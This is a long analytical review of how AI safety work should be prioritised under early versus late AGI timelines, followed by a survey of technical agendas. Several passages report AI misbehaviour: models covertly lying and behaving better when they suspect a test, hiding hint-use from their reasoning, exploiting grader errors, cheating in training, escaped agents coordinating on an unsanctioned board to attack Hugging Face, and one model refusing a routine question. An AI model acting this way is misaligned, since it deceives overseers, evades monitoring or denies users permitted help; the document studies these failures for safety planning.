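Greenblatt's last reason is that work aimed at early arrival usually remains useful if AI comes late, while work aimed at late arrival is less often useful if AI comes early. This matters because the rule ranks scenarios, but people choose between projects, which can be useful in more than one scenario. Suppose again that early arrival has a 25% chance, and that leverage is the same either way. A project aimed at early arrival that keeps 80% of its value if AI comes late scores 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.8, or 0.85. A project aimed at late arrival that keeps 20% of its value if AI comes early scores 0.75 + 0.25 × 0.2, or 0.80. The early project scores higher even though late arrival is three times as likely.

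It would lose if it kept only 70% of its value. Greenblatt's view of how much carries over is a judgment from experience, and some work on today's systems will certainly become obsolete. Ord observes that nine years ago neither large language models nor the transformer design they are built on existed. A researcher who had prepared in detail for the AI of that time would have had to redo much of that work.

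### Counting the value of the future

*Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a Forethought research note by Mia Taylor and the philosopher William MacAskill, responds to this case. It compares scenarios in which AI fully automates AI research by the end of 2027, 2035 or 2045. Taylor and MacAskill agree that early arrival is more neglected and more dangerous, but think the usual argument leaves out several advantages of having more time.

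One is growth. The effective altruism community, which supplies much of the money and staff for AI safety, has historically grown by 10–25% a year. If that continued, its resources would be two to six times as large in eight years, and about six to 55 times as large in 18. People would also understand the problem better by then. Some important dangers, such as a small group using AI to stage a coup, have received in-depth analysis only in the last few years.

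Growth adds less leverage than one might expect from these numbers. Suppose each doubling of the field's total resources does the same amount of good. If both the investment and the field's total resources grow sixfold, a dollar invested today becomes six dollars, but each does only a sixth as much good as a dollar does now. The original dollar therefore has the same leverage whether AI arrives early or late. If governments also contribute and the total grows faster than the investment, the dollar has less leverage when AI arrives late. Taylor and MacAskill acknowledge that there will probably be fewer great opportunities by then.

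Their more original point is that the benefit of reducing the risk of an AI takeover depends on how good the future would be without one. The benefit equals the reduction in risk multiplied by the value of that future, so preventing a takeover achieves less if a dictator or a war then ruins the future anyway. To compare dates, we therefore need to estimate how well the future would go after people narrowly avoided a takeover in 2027, 2035 or 2045.

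Taylor and MacAskill assume that most of the future's expected value comes from the chance of a nearly ideal outcome. They break that chance into four conditions, each estimated on the assumption that the earlier ones hold:

- Fewer than 20 people do not end up controlling almost all the world's resources within about a century.
- No other global catastrophe occurs, such as a great-power war or an engineered pandemic.
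- Enough people with good values hold power, meaning values that would lead somewhere very good after careful reflection.
- Those people do not settle on fixed values too early, absorb corrupting ideas or fail to strike bargains with others who want different things.

The last row below multiplies the four estimates in each column.

| | Taylor, 2027 | Taylor, 2035 | Taylor, 2045 | MacAskill, 2027 | MacAskill, 2035 | MacAskill, 2045 |
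|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No extreme concentration of power | 76% | 80% | 75% | 80.1% | 86.5% | 80.1% |
| No other catastrophe | 97% | 96% | 95% | 98.5% | 97% | 95.5% |
| Good enough values in power | 57% | 65% | 55% | 16% | 19.5% | 13.7% |
| No failure of reflection or bargaining | 50% | 55% | 40% | 34.5% | 41.6% | 40.1% |
| Product | 0.210 | 0.275 | 0.157 | 0.044 | 0.068 | 0.042 |

Taylor and MacAskill both rate the future highest if AI arrives in 2035. They value that future more than one where AI arrives in 2027, by a factor of 1.31 on Taylor's estimates and 1.56 on MacAskill's. (The note gives 1.29 and 1.54 because it uses rounded products.) So lowering the risk of takeover by one percentage point if AI arrives in 2035 does as much good as lowering it by about 1.3 points if AI arrives in 2027 on Taylor's estimates, or by a little over 1.5 points on MacAskill's.

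The note gives Taylor's product for 2045 as 0.14, but the four entries multiply to about 0.16. With this correction, someone would need to achieve 75% more risk reduction in 2045 than in 2035 to do equal good, rather than the 93% more stated in the note. MacAskill's equivalent figure is about 60%. The correction doesn't change the order of the three dates.

The peak in 2035 occurs because power can become concentrated in two ways, one more likely if AI arrives early and the other if it arrives late. Taylor puts the probability that the United States gains a decisive advantage over all rivals at 85% if AI arrives in 2027, 55% in 2035 and 35% in 2045. For China, the figures are 10%, 30% and 50%. If China dominates, Taylor puts the chance of extreme concentration of power at about 50%. If the United States dominates, the chance falls from 22% in 2027 to 10% in 2035 and 7% in 2045, because a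 slower takeoff makes a coup harder and the world has longer to prepare. The two routes together give a total risk of about 24% in 2027, 21% in 2035 and 27% in 2045, close to what the table implies.

However, the first two conditions account for little of the gap between 2027 and 2035. If only those two differed between the dates, 2035 would be 4% better than 2027 by Taylor's estimates and 6% better by MacAskill's. Nearly all the rest of the gap comes from the rows on values and reflection. Taylor calls the numbers there "illegible guesses", and MacAskill was especially unsure of the last row. Concentration of power does matter more than its own row suggests, because rule by a hundred people would not count as extreme concentration but would still make good values less likely to prevail.

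Taylor and MacAskill say that a slightly different model, or the same exercise on another day, could easily have made 2027 come out best. They think it matters more that planners include the value of the future at all. That seems right, because leaving it out was a real gap in the argument for focusing on early arrival. But their estimate is weak evidence about which date comes out best once that value is included.

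The note also sets aside the probability of each date, so the ratios don't include it. Suppose a researcher could reduce takeover risk twice as much if AI came in 2027 as if it came in 2035. On Taylor's figures, the 2027 scenario would deserve more attention as long as it was at least 65% as likely as the 2035 one. On MacAskill's, it would have to be at least 78% as likely.

### Different advice for researchers, funders and others

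Taylor and MacAskill conclude that the answer depends on what a person can contribute. Experienced researchers and policymakers who can start at once should probably focus on early arrival, because they can plausibly reduce risk enough in that case to exceed the break-even ratio. Funders should focus on arrival closer to 2035. If AI arrives in 2027, the field will run short of skilled people before it runs short of money, and it could hardly spend tens of billions of dollars well by then. Later arrival gives new organisations time to grow. It also makes a slow takeoff more likely, in which funders could pay for large amounts of research by AIs that people can still control.

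Much of the field's wealth also comes from investments in leading AI companies. Those holdings would be worth most if AI arrived soon, when the field would have little time to spend the money. If progress stalled, they might crash just as the field gained time to use them. A funder who wants to support work in the 2030s therefore has a reason to sell some holdings now, even if that means missing further gains.

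Funders can also mistake the advice to think about 2035 for permission to wait. *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* (Gates, 2026) argues that organisations campaigning to slow AI need money within weeks, not months, because moving money takes time and turning it into results takes longer. Gates once ran such an organisation and so may overrate the need, but the point about delay applies to any grant. A funder who gives any weight to AI arriving in 2027 has to send out the money for that case almost immediately.

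The third group works to improve the future in ways other than preventing takeover, for example by making coups harder or improving public debate. This work matters only if no takeover occurs, which Taylor and MacAskill expect to be more likely if AI arrives later. They are unsure whether the work could then improve the future more or less. People would know more by then, but today's AI safety community has unusually close links to the leading companies, and it would lose influence if a government or China took over development. Taylor and MacAskill tentatively recommend that this group plan for 2045.

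Greenblatt finds this the most persuasive argument against his position. It would defeat his advice for the field as a whole if a large share of all effort should go to improving the future and that work has more leverage when AI comes late. He currently rejects both claims but says he is very uncertain.

### Hedging, betting and switching

Ord distinguishes between hedging against early arrival and betting on it. Hedging means giving early arrival somewhat more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when the world will be least prepared. Betting means acting as if AI will come early. He thinks governments, universities and civil society should hedge much more than they do. People who already work on AI safety hedge heavily, and Ord worries that some of them are now betting. For example, 80,000 Hours, an organisation that gives career advice, has shifted its focus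 towards AGI because it thinks AGI could plausibly arrive within several years and that people can best influence it before laws and norms settle.

Ord gives his five-year book as an example of a project that this attitude rules out too quickly. On his forecast, the book has a one-in-five chance of being too late, which reduces its expected value by only a fifth. The book would still be the better choice if finishing it in time would do at least 1.25 times as much good as the best quick alternative. Ord adds that people's best option is often several times better than their second best. He guesses that when someone's best option needs five to ten years, they should stick with it in about half of cases, even after allowing for AI timelines and the extra value of working now, while the field is small.

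With Greenblatt's probabilities, the book would lose half its value, so before that discount it would have to be worth twice as much as the alternative. With Kokotajlo's latest forecasts, it would have to be worth more than twice as much. The discount is therefore much larger for some forecasters than for others, but it doesn't rule out every slow project, because founding a research field or an organisation can multiply a person's impact by far more than two. Ord and MacAskill launched Giving What We Can in 2009 to persuade people to donate part of their income, and more than 10,000 have since joined. Ord says launching it did thousands of times as much good as his own donations would have.

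Toby Ord has also seen the harm in assuming too little time. Before he wrote *The Precipice*, his book on existential risk, he wondered whether AGI was already too close for the book to matter. There was time, and he often meets people who chose their work because of the book. He then decided it was too late to write another, and now thinks he gave that argument too much weight.

Delaney gives a reason to prepare for early AI first, whether or not it is likely. People who do so can move to longer projects if AI doesn't arrive early, but if it does, those who planned for a later date can't recover the lost years. Taylor and MacAskill partly agree, since research aimed at 2027 would also leave a community of researchers who could take up other problems. Delaney makes an exception for work that can't be rushed at the end, such as building a movement.

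The switch also has to happen, and it can keep being postponed, as the forecasts of AI safety researcher Nikola Jurkovic show. Jurkovic wrote *Orienting to 3 year AGI timelines* with a median date of 2027 for AGI. By February 2026 the median had moved to the end of 2029. In November, after METR's report on Anthropic, Jurkovic changed it back to about the end of 2027. Someone who always expects AI in two or three years will never see a good time to start a ten-year project, even if ten years pass in which it could have been finished.

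A fixed date for reviewing the focus on early AI would help. Valentine (2025), in *Consider chilling out in 2028*, proposed that people who expect imminent catastrophe should seriously reconsider if the situation in 2028 feels much as it did in mid-2025. The condition is vague, as Valentine admits, and AI has already changed too much since 2025 for it to apply in its original form. A measurable condition would be more useful, for instance that AI has not doubled the speed of AI research by a certain date.

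### The same question for takeoff speed

A similar question is whether to prepare for a fast or a slow takeoff. In a 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project, Cotton-Barratt and Ord argue that technical safety researchers should concentrate on fast takeoff. In a slow takeoff, researchers would eventually see what kind of AI they were dealing with, which could make their work several times more valuable. But society would also see the danger coming and might do hundreds of times as much safety work as it had done before, so whatever a few researchers did in advance would make little difference. In a fast takeoff, their early work might be most of the safety work done.

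For broader strategy, however, Cotton-Barratt and Ord say it is a mistake to assume a fast takeoff, because strategy can affect which kind of takeoff happens. Their example is neuromorphic AI, which imitates the structure of the brain. It would be hard to understand, so anyone who assumed a fast takeoff would want to avoid it. But that may also make it harder for the AI to improve itself. If so, a fast takeoff would be less likely, and neuromorphic AI might be the safer choice overall.

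The rule of probability times leverage leaves out this effect because it treats the probabilities as fixed. Suppose the chance of a good outcome is 80% in a slow takeoff and 40% in a fast one, and the two are equally likely. Research that raises the chance of a good outcome in a fast takeoff by three percentage points raises the overall chance by 1.5 points. A policy that makes a slow takeoff five percentage points more likely, without changing the chance of a good outcome in either case, raises the overall chance by two points. A planner who asked only where effort has the most leverage would not consider this policy.

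The technical half of the argument is weaker today than it was in 2014. Cotton-Barratt and Ord wrote when nobody knew what advanced AI would look like, so almost all the useful work lay in the future. Researchers can now study systems that may be direct predecessors of dangerous ones, which makes present work more valuable in either kind of takeoff. The field has also grown a good deal, although it is still small compared with the number of people who could join if a slow takeoff caused widespread alarm.

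### A call to redirect effort to the next 6 to 12 months

The debate became much more urgent in November 2026. Jurkovic (2026), in *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, suggested a median date of early 2028 for superintelligence if nobody slows development. If the leading company has not solved alignment by the time AI takes over AI research, Jurkovic argues, avoiding catastrophe will in many cases require a pause or a sharp slowdown within 6 to 12 months. Most people in AI safety without technical jobs are working on things that won't pay off that soon, and Jurkovic thinks they should probably move to one of three campaigns:

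- persuading AI companies to slow down without waiting for governments;
- lobbying California for a law or executive order;
- lobbying the US federal government, but only if there is an incident about ten times as serious as the one in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into the AI platform Hugging Face.

Jurkovic still wants some people to keep working on alignment and on controlling the first automated researchers, in case superintelligence does arrive soon. Jurkovic also wants outside technical groups to measure AI progress and investigate incidents, which would provide the evidence and tools a pause would need.

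Greenblatt asks how to do the most good if AI comes soon, whereas Jurkovic mainly wants to stop it from coming so soon. Leaving aside whether a slowdown would be good, the case for putting effort into Jurkovic's proposal depends on how likely early arrival is, how much a campaign could achieve in the time and how much of the work would still be useful later.

How likely early arrival has to be to justify focusing on it depends on how much good each kind of work would do in each case. Suppose a long-term project does one unit of good if AI comes late and none if it comes early, while a campaign does one unit if AI comes early and half a unit if it comes late. The campaign is better if the chance of early arrival is more than one in three. If the campaign would instead do three units of good in the early case, any chance above one in seven is enough. Erdil puts the chance of an intelligence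 explosion before 2029 at 20%, and Kokotajlo puts it at more than 50%. Only Kokotajlo's estimate exceeds the first threshold, but both exceed the second. In the debate Patel hosted, the two agreed that their probabilities were not hugely different and that the world needs a workable plan on either view.

It is harder to judge how much such a campaign would achieve. By Jurkovic's count, only 15 people work full time on AI safety legislation in California, so the next few could add a lot. But Moses (2026), in *California State Politics AI Safety Overview*, found that bills there usually take effect the following January. A bill passed in the autumn of 2027 would apply only from 2028, after Jurkovic's window had closed. To act sooner, supporters would need a two-thirds vote for an urgency clause, a place in the state budget, an executive order or emergency powers. Moses considers this much harder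 than passing an ordinary bill, though not impossible.

The case for moving some people into these campaigns is therefore good, but the case for moving most of them is weaker. Someone with contacts in Sacramento or inside an AI company may well have more influence in these campaigns than anywhere else. A specialist in Chinese AI policy probably would not, and would leave behind work that uses knowledge built up over years. A few dozen extra lobbyists could make a group of 15 far more effective, but several hundred would compete for the attention of the same legislators.

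Mowshowitz offers a useful test: a plan should work both if AI arrives in 2027 and if it arrives later. He has seen no plan that would make superintelligence likely to go well if someone builds it in 2027, so he too wants more time. He also stresses that when progress is accelerating, small errors in estimating the rate of acceleration can shift the predicted date a great deal.

Almost no individual project could pass this test. A doctorate fails the first part, and a six-month campaign may fail the second. The test makes more sense for the field as a whole, which needs some work that produces results in 2027 and some that would still be productive in 2035. A single project can be judged by what would remain if the forecast date turned out to be wrong. Jurkovic's technical proposals do well by this standard, since groups that can measure AI progress inside companies would be valuable in any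 year. A lobbying campaign does well if it leaves behind a law or lasting relationships with legislators, but badly if its whole message is that disaster will strike in 2027, because the same people will have to persuade the same officials again in 2030.

The leader of PauseAI US, which campaigns for an indefinite halt to the most advanced AI development, argues in *Enough about AI timelines* that most new forecasts should not change what anyone with a strong plan is doing. On this view, people have known for at least two years that the danger is too high and too close, and a plan so fragile that every small update matters is probably not worth working on. This is a reasonable argument against changing course every month. It is less convincing for updates as large as those of 2026, which can change whether a five-year project is expected to finish in time.

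### Dividing people and money

A single person often has to choose one scenario, since few people can do two specialised jobs, but a whole field can divide its effort. The best division depends on how quickly returns diminish. If each doubling of effort on a scenario does the same amount of good, effort should be proportional to the scenario's probability times leverage. With Levin's figures, the shares are 44% for the years before 2029, 24% for 2029–2032, 19% for 2033–2036 and 13% for later. If returns diminish more slowly, so that four times the effort does twice the good, the shares are about 63%, 19%, 12% and 6%. Even with a threefold advantage for early work, a substantial part of the field should prepare for later dates unless returns are close to constant.

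This calculation treats all the work as if people did it at once. But if AI doesn't arrive early, everyone can then turn to the late case, which is the central point in Cotton-Barratt's argument for starting with the early one. Suppose AI will arrive either in five years, with a 25% chance, or in ten. Suppose also that each doubling of effort does equal good in both cases, and that work on one case doesn't help with the other. If the field stays the same size, it should spend half of its first five years' effort on the early case, twice the share it would get based on probability alone. If the field will be twice as large in the second five years, the share rises to three quarters, because the late case will get more effort later.

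That result assumes that work on the late case loses nothing by waiting. Taylor and MacAskill warn that much of it loses value if delayed. Some kinds of work are worth far more if they start early, and Ord's 2014 essay for the Global Priorities Project names several, including work that sets the field's direction, improves its skills or helps it grow. If an hour of such work now is worth four hours in the second period, the share for the early case in the same example drops from 75% to 37.5%. People suited to founding fields or training others should therefore be the last to move to urgent projects, even when the field as a whole should favour the early case.

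Age and position matter as well. Delaney suggests that people who already work at leading AI companies or in key government posts should concentrate on very early arrival, and secondary-school students on later dates, even if they all hold the same forecast. A student can do little about AI in 2027 but could be influential by 2035. Taylor and MacAskill apply the same reasoning to projects. Recruiting students, supporting candidates for junior political offices and building up AI safety research in China are useful mainly if AI comes late, while detailed plans for using existing safety techniques are useful mainly if it comes soon.

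Money is easier to divide between the early and late cases than researchers' time, because funders can save money but researchers can't save unused hours. A foundation that finds few good projects for 2027 can keep the rest of its money for 2035. It should still pay early for slow work that the late case depends on, such as training researchers, because money spent in 2034 can't give anyone ten years' experience by 2035.

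Anyone deciding where to add effort also needs to know where it already goes. Jurkovic thinks most nontechnical people are working on things that will produce results too late. Levin suspects the field as a whole divides its effort roughly correctly, and Ord thinks it may already put too much into the case where AI arrives early. None of them counts the people and money now going to each case, so part of their disagreement may be about what the field is doing rather than what it should do.

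## Which technical research depends on how much time is left?

Some technical alignment research produces results within weeks, and some may take decades. A few projects would lose nearly all their value if the leading AI systems stopped being language models. Most projects also depend on an assumption about takeoff, that findings from today's models will still be true of much more capable ones.

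### Testing new models

Evaluations test what a model can do or tends to do. Some measure dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help make a biological weapon. Others check for misalignment, including scheming, in which a model hides its aims or actions from the people responsible for it.

The usefulness of evaluations depends little on when advanced AI arrives but a great deal on takeoff speed. A team that already has staff and equipment can write a new test in weeks or months, so evaluations are useful even if advanced AI arrives very soon. But they quickly become outdated. Time horizons are doubling every 3.6 months, so if a set of tasks takes six months to build, the tasks must be about three times as long as the best model can manage when the work starts, or they will be too easy by the time they are ready. If progress became ten times as fast during takeoff, the tasks would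 have to be about 100,000 times as long. Given today's time horizon of 27 hours, each task would take one person more than 1,000 years.

In *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*, Schoen, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested whether training could stop two OpenAI models from acting covertly, for example by lying or secretly breaking a rule. They taught the models to recall and apply written principles against such behaviour, then ran 26 evaluations. In one model, o3, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%. But the trained models also mentioned more often in their reasoning that they might be in a test, and further experiments showed that models behaved better when they believed this. Some of the improvement may therefore disappear in real use. If more capable models recognise tests more reliably, good test results will be weaker evidence that a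 model behaves well outside them.

Most evaluations give a model a task and record what it does, which would work for almost any kind of AI. But the researchers noticed the models' suspicions only because the models wrote them down.

### Reasoning that people can read

The written reasoning of today's models, called a chain of thought, already lets people and other AI models check for deception, so this safeguard can be used with almost no lead time. The research involves measuring how well the text reflects the real causes of a model's behaviour and finding which kinds of training make it less accurate.

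Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, found that models' written reasoning often omits what influenced their answers. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favoured a certain answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 39% of the time. Both models mentioned hints less often on the harder of two question sets.

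Following a hint takes no working out, so it is unusually hard to detect by reading the model's text. A model that needs many written steps to solve a problem has less room to hide them. Geoffrey Irving, a former chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute who now works at the research organisation Resolution, doubts that safety can rest on this. In a June 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, he pointed out that people often reach an answer by intuition and only then come up with reasons for it. He thinks intelligence in general works this way, including in machines.

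Training can also accidentally make reasoning less readable. Irving described research by David Africa at the Institute in which training models to be consistent could do this, but a lighter kind of training avoided it. *Media Monitor* (2026), a news summary of Irving's October essay for TIME, reports that he thinks the ability to hide thoughts is increasingly common in the latest and most capable models.

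Research on readable reasoning is therefore worth most if advanced AI arrives soon, while models still think in text.

### Looking inside the network

Interpretability researchers study the calculations inside a neural network, which can reveal things that don't appear in its output. Their simplest tool is the linear probe. To build one that detects deception, they record the network's internal activity when it is deceiving a user and when it is not, then fit a simple formula that tells the two apart. A probe can be ready in months, but a complete explanation of why a large model behaves as it does may be many years away, if it is possible at all.

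Marks, Treutlein and colleagues (2025) tested the available methods in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*. They trained a model to exploit errors in the software that grades models' answers during training, then asked four teams who did not know this to find out what was wrong with it. Three teams could examine the network and its training data, and all three found the hidden objective. The fourth could only exchange messages with the model, and failed. The successful teams searched the training data and questioned the model as well as examining the network, so interpretability only partly explains their success. An objective that nobody had planted might be harder to find.

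A probe can work on any neural network, but researchers have to refit it for each new model and check that it still detects what they think it does. In a fast takeoff they might have only days to do this. General knowledge of how networks store information would probably remain useful even if language models were replaced, provided the replacement was also a neural network.

### An agenda built for early arrival

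In *What's the short timeline plan?* (January 2025), Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, a group that tests models for scheming, combined these methods into a research agenda in case AGI arrives early. He imagined a company that expects to build AGI by 2027 and will accept a delay of at most three months. In his median forecast, AI could reliably do eight-hour machine learning tasks in 2026 and replace a top researcher at an AI company in 2027.

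Hobbhahn set two minimum goals for that point. The company must be able to protect its models from most hacking operations by leading states, and the first AI that greatly speeds up research must not be scheming successfully. He proposed keeping models' reasoning readable, even if that doubled running costs in ordinary use and raised them up to fivefold where the stakes are high. He wanted each company to have a full team building monitors for both reasoning and actions, including probes, which a company could run by the thousands at almost no extra cost. He also suggested searching 100 million real responses for signs of scheming. If models' reasoning stopped being readable, he would rely mainly on control, meaning precautions that limit the harm a model could do even if it were scheming.

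Nearly two years later, the timeline looks about right. METR's figure of 27 hours is well above eight, although a model that fails half the time is far from reliable. Lifland and his co-authors now also forecast automated researchers in 2027.

Hobbhahn's cautious assumptions about science have also held up. He expected better versions of existing tools but no breakthrough strong enough to rely on by itself. The leading companies' strategy, as Irving described it in June 2026, still combined training models to have a good character, using AI to help supervise AI, and watching closely for bad behaviour. Christiano told Patel in November that no single current approach has a better than even chance of letting people control superintelligence. The best models are still language models trained heavily with reinforcement learning, as Hobbhahn assumed, and no major international treaty on AI exists.

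His assumptions about secrecy and security have proved less accurate. In his default scenario, the US government helped protect the most advanced models and the public had no access to them. Anthropic did restrict Claude Mythos Preview, a model with exceptional hacking ability, to selected organisations in April 2026, but it released a model of the same class for general use two months later.

The security goal is still some way off. Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026), in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, recount that AI agents began breaking loose inside OpenAI in May 2026 and were hacking other companies by July. Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who posts as So8res, are advocates who wrote a book arguing that superhuman AI would kill everyone, but METR's findings about the attack on Hugging Face were also alarming. About 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had communicated on an unsanctioned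 message board, and about 700 had joined the attack. Christiano argues that companies should stop improving their algorithms until they can protect their models and research secrets from theft.

The incident is also a warning about relying on monitors. If agents were escaping in May and could still attack another company in July, either the monitoring missed them or nobody responded well enough to what it found.

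Hobbhahn's agenda suits short timelines because almost everything in it can start now with existing tools. It would become less useful over time, since models' reasoning might stop being readable and a monitor built for one company's models may be useless for another's. Better security and a deeper understanding of scheming would keep much of their value. The agenda also depends on takeoff speed, because it only covers the period up to the first AI that can replace top researchers. Hobbhahn hoped that such a system could do a century's worth of safety research in under a year, which requires a takeoff slow enough to leave that much time.

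Hobbhahn also pointed out an inconsistency in his own plan. A company that refuses to wait more than three months might well refuse to pay several times as much for readable reasoning. A plan designed for a short deadline can therefore still fail because companies in that much of a hurry won't pay for its safeguards.

### Supervising systems more capable than the supervisor

Companies train models partly by rewarding answers that people or other models judge to be good. This fails once the judges can no longer tell good answers from bad ones. Scalable oversight is research on supervising AI beyond that point, usually with help from other AI. In debate, for example, two models argue for opposite answers and a weaker judge picks the winner. Researchers hope that a false claim is harder to defend than a true one.

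Beth Barnes ran experiments at OpenAI in which human debaters argued about physics problems in front of a judge who did not know the answers. A dishonest debater could win with a long, complicated argument that contained a mistake neither side could find. The honest debater could say only that something seemed wrong, and the dishonest one could reply that a real flaw would be easy to point out. Irving, who hired Barnes, told 80,000 Hours that the problem could affect every known form of scalable oversight and that nobody has a good solution.

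In *Scaling Laws for Scalable Oversight*, Engels, Baek and colleagues (2025) estimated how supervision deteriorates as the gap in ability grows. They had language models of different strengths play four games between a supervisor and a system trying to get past it. They used the results to calculate how well a chain of supervisors would work if each model checked a somewhat stronger one. For a total gap of 400 Elo points, at which the stronger of two chess players would expect to score about 91%, the estimated success rate was 52% in debate, 13.5% in the party game Mafia, 10% in finding hidden flaws in code and 9% in a war game. These rates fell further as the supervised systems became stronger.

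Even the best of these rates would be far too low for a dangerous system. But they are extrapolations from simple games, and better methods could improve them. Such methods are hard to test because models can't yet do what the methods require. Irving says models lose accuracy after a couple of turns of debate, whereas people can argue for hours and exchange hundreds of points.

Scalable oversight probably needs years of lead time, since five to eight years of research have identified several obstacles without removing them. Most versions also assume gradual progress, because each generation of models has to be close enough in capability to the next to supervise it. They assume less about language models. Debate, for example, needs systems that can argue in a form people understand, but its logic doesn't depend on how those systems work.

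Scalable oversight could also do harm if a forecast is wrong. Irving believes that companies already use models' judgments to train other models on tasks without checkable answers. Better judges would therefore make AI more capable as well as safer. A company might accept the added capability because it expects a long, slow takeoff, and then find that it has made a fast takeoff happen sooner.

### Do lessons carry over to stronger models?

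Companies get nearly all their evidence about alignment from models that people can still supervise. They hope that methods that work on one generation of models will work on the next with some repairs. Irving and Dario Amodei argued about this in 2018 or 2019, when both worked at OpenAI. As Irving recalls, Amodei thought that if a company trained a model on enough good behaviour and then made it larger, the good behaviour would generalise. Irving expected a sudden change somewhere between human level and superintelligence, and nobody has data from models past that point.

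Researchers have good reasons to keep working on present systems. Experiments produced most of the progress in machine learning over several decades, and Irving accepts that they have also helped with everyday safety problems. If companies release new models often, each will differ only a little from the one before, so researchers can find what has stopped working and fix it.

Good behaviour in one area also seems to carry over to others. Irving describes research by Owain Evans and others in which a model trained to write insecure code also began to praise dictators. Later work at OpenAI found that training on good behaviour generalised too. If a model learns related traits together, developers don't have to anticipate every situation it will meet.

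Irving's experience has made him more doubtful. Around 2022 he worked on Sparrow, a DeepMind model that mostly answered factual questions and had learned to avoid racist statements. When the team also trained it to write poetry, it still avoided racism in its factual answers but would write racist poems. A more capable model might apply the rule to both. Irving grants that generalisation may improve with capability but thinks companies rely on this too much. He says Claude Fable refused a routine question about his rental contract because it mistook the request for a cyberattack.

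He also uses the board game Go to explain why the trouble could start only at high ability. A program trained to beat an opponent of fixed strength soon learns tricks that work only on that opponent, and then loses badly to a strong player. A human judge's ability is fixed too. While a model is weaker than the judge, the easiest way to earn a reward is to do the work well. Once the model is stronger, the easiest way may be to exploit the judge's mistakes, and no experiment on weaker models would have shown this.

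Rohin Shah, a former colleague of Irving's at DeepMind, has given a reason to worry less about models trying to take over the world. Companies mostly train models on tasks that last a week or at most a month, which is too short for a takeover to be a useful strategy, so models won't learn to attempt one. Irving replies that a model could spend a week writing a plan that takes years, and then carry it out in steps that each take less than a week.

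Patel reports that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed in November about how much it matters that current AIs mostly seem nice. Many models cheat in small ways during training, but so far none has tried to take over the world. An optimist can see this as a sign that the misbehaviour is limited. Irving thinks models may simply lack the ability to take over, and sees no strong reason why one that cheats on small things would become honest when it could gain far more.

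A slow takeoff gives researchers more time between models, but it doesn't ensure that the last model people can supervise resembles the first one they can't. If the two differ sharply, the extra time helps if researchers notice the failure and know how to fix it. The main danger is a model that has learned to satisfy its judges, because researchers may see nothing wrong.

Researchers can imitate part of the problem of judging superintelligent systems before those systems exist. In Barnes's experiments, the judge had less information than the debaters, while the experimenters knew the right answer. Resolution plans more small experiments of this kind, along with mathematical models of how superintelligent systems might behave. Irving thinks such work would complement the companies' experiments on their newest models. A small experiment can show that a method fails when the judge is outmatched,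 but showing that it works for superintelligence is much harder because the experimenters have to guess which features of superintelligence matter.

Irving (2026) argues in the TIME essay *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* that people can't expect to settle these debates until it is too late to change course. He puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50% because so many basic questions remain open. He wants a pause in AI development now, but does not think the technical problem is hopeless. In an August 2026 debate that gustaf (2026) published as *Transcript*, Eliezer Yudkowsky said that current human institutions cannot align superintelligence, and Irving signalled strong disagreement.

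Irving's doubts are a good reason to put much more effort into research that doesn't need lessons from present systems to carry over to superintelligence. They are a weaker reason to abandon work on present systems, because even if the lessons from that work don't apply to superintelligence, they may apply to the systems that come just before it, which will also be dangerous.

### Mathematical theories of agency

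Some researchers try to describe in general terms what it means for a system to have goals, model the world and reason about itself. This field, often called agent foundations, does not start from any particular AI system, so it does not depend on language models or a gradual takeoff.

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved a theorem of this kind in *General Agents Need World Models*. It applies to an agent that can reliably achieve many different multi-step goals in an environment it can fully observe. Anyone who watches which goals such an agent pursues when offered a choice can extract a predictive model of its environment. The extracted model is more accurate when the agent is more capable and can handle longer goals, so the theorem, unlike most experimental findings, becomes more informative as AI gets stronger. But real environments are only partly observable, and knowing how an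 agent expects the world to behave is not enough to control what it wants.

The drawback of this research is its lead time, which nobody can estimate well. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026, founded the Mathematical AI Safety Institute that September to bring more mathematicians into the field. In *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, Gowers (2026) reports that Tsimerman readily admits a treaty to slow AI would probably do far more for safety, especially in the short term. Gowers, who sits on the institute's advisory panel, calculates that reducing the chance of extinction by 0.1 percentage points would save more than eight million lives in expectation. That justifies trying something with a small chance of success, but the same people might still achieve more by working on something else.

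Irving expects theory to advance faster than it used to, because AI is especially good at work that a computer can check, such as proofs. If he is right, how long mathematical research takes will depend increasingly on how good AI is. A breakthrough that would have taken until 2050 might come in 2028, though perhaps only months before it is needed.

### Formal guarantees and the falling cost of proof

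Formal verification means proving that a program meets a precise requirement, with a computer checking every step. Some researchers hope to give similar guarantees for AI that acts in the physical world. They would need a mathematical model of the relevant part of the world, a precise definition of what counts as safe, and a proof that the AI's actions meet that definition. Safeguarded AI, a programme of the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, works towards this. In the programme's thesis, Ammann (2026) proposes using AI to make the modelling and verification much faster and broader.

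Writing proofs used to take so much work that even modest formal verification was impractical. Verifying the 8,700 lines of code in the core of the seL4 operating system took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof, according to *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025). That is 435 lines of verified code per person-year.

AI has since greatly reduced this work. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem* (September 2026) presented a computer-checked proof of the theorem that Claude had written in 11 days, largely on its own. The proof has 13 million lines and includes 29,500 intermediate theorems. In 2024, mathematicians had begun a multi-year effort to produce such a proof.

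The following month, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) described similar progress with ordinary software. In a project with the company Theorem, Claude proved security properties of 123 open-source libraries (collections of code that other programs reuse) and found bugs that had gone unnoticed for years. The guarantees are narrow. For example, one type shows that certain test programs built from a library cannot crash with a memory error on any input up to a set size.

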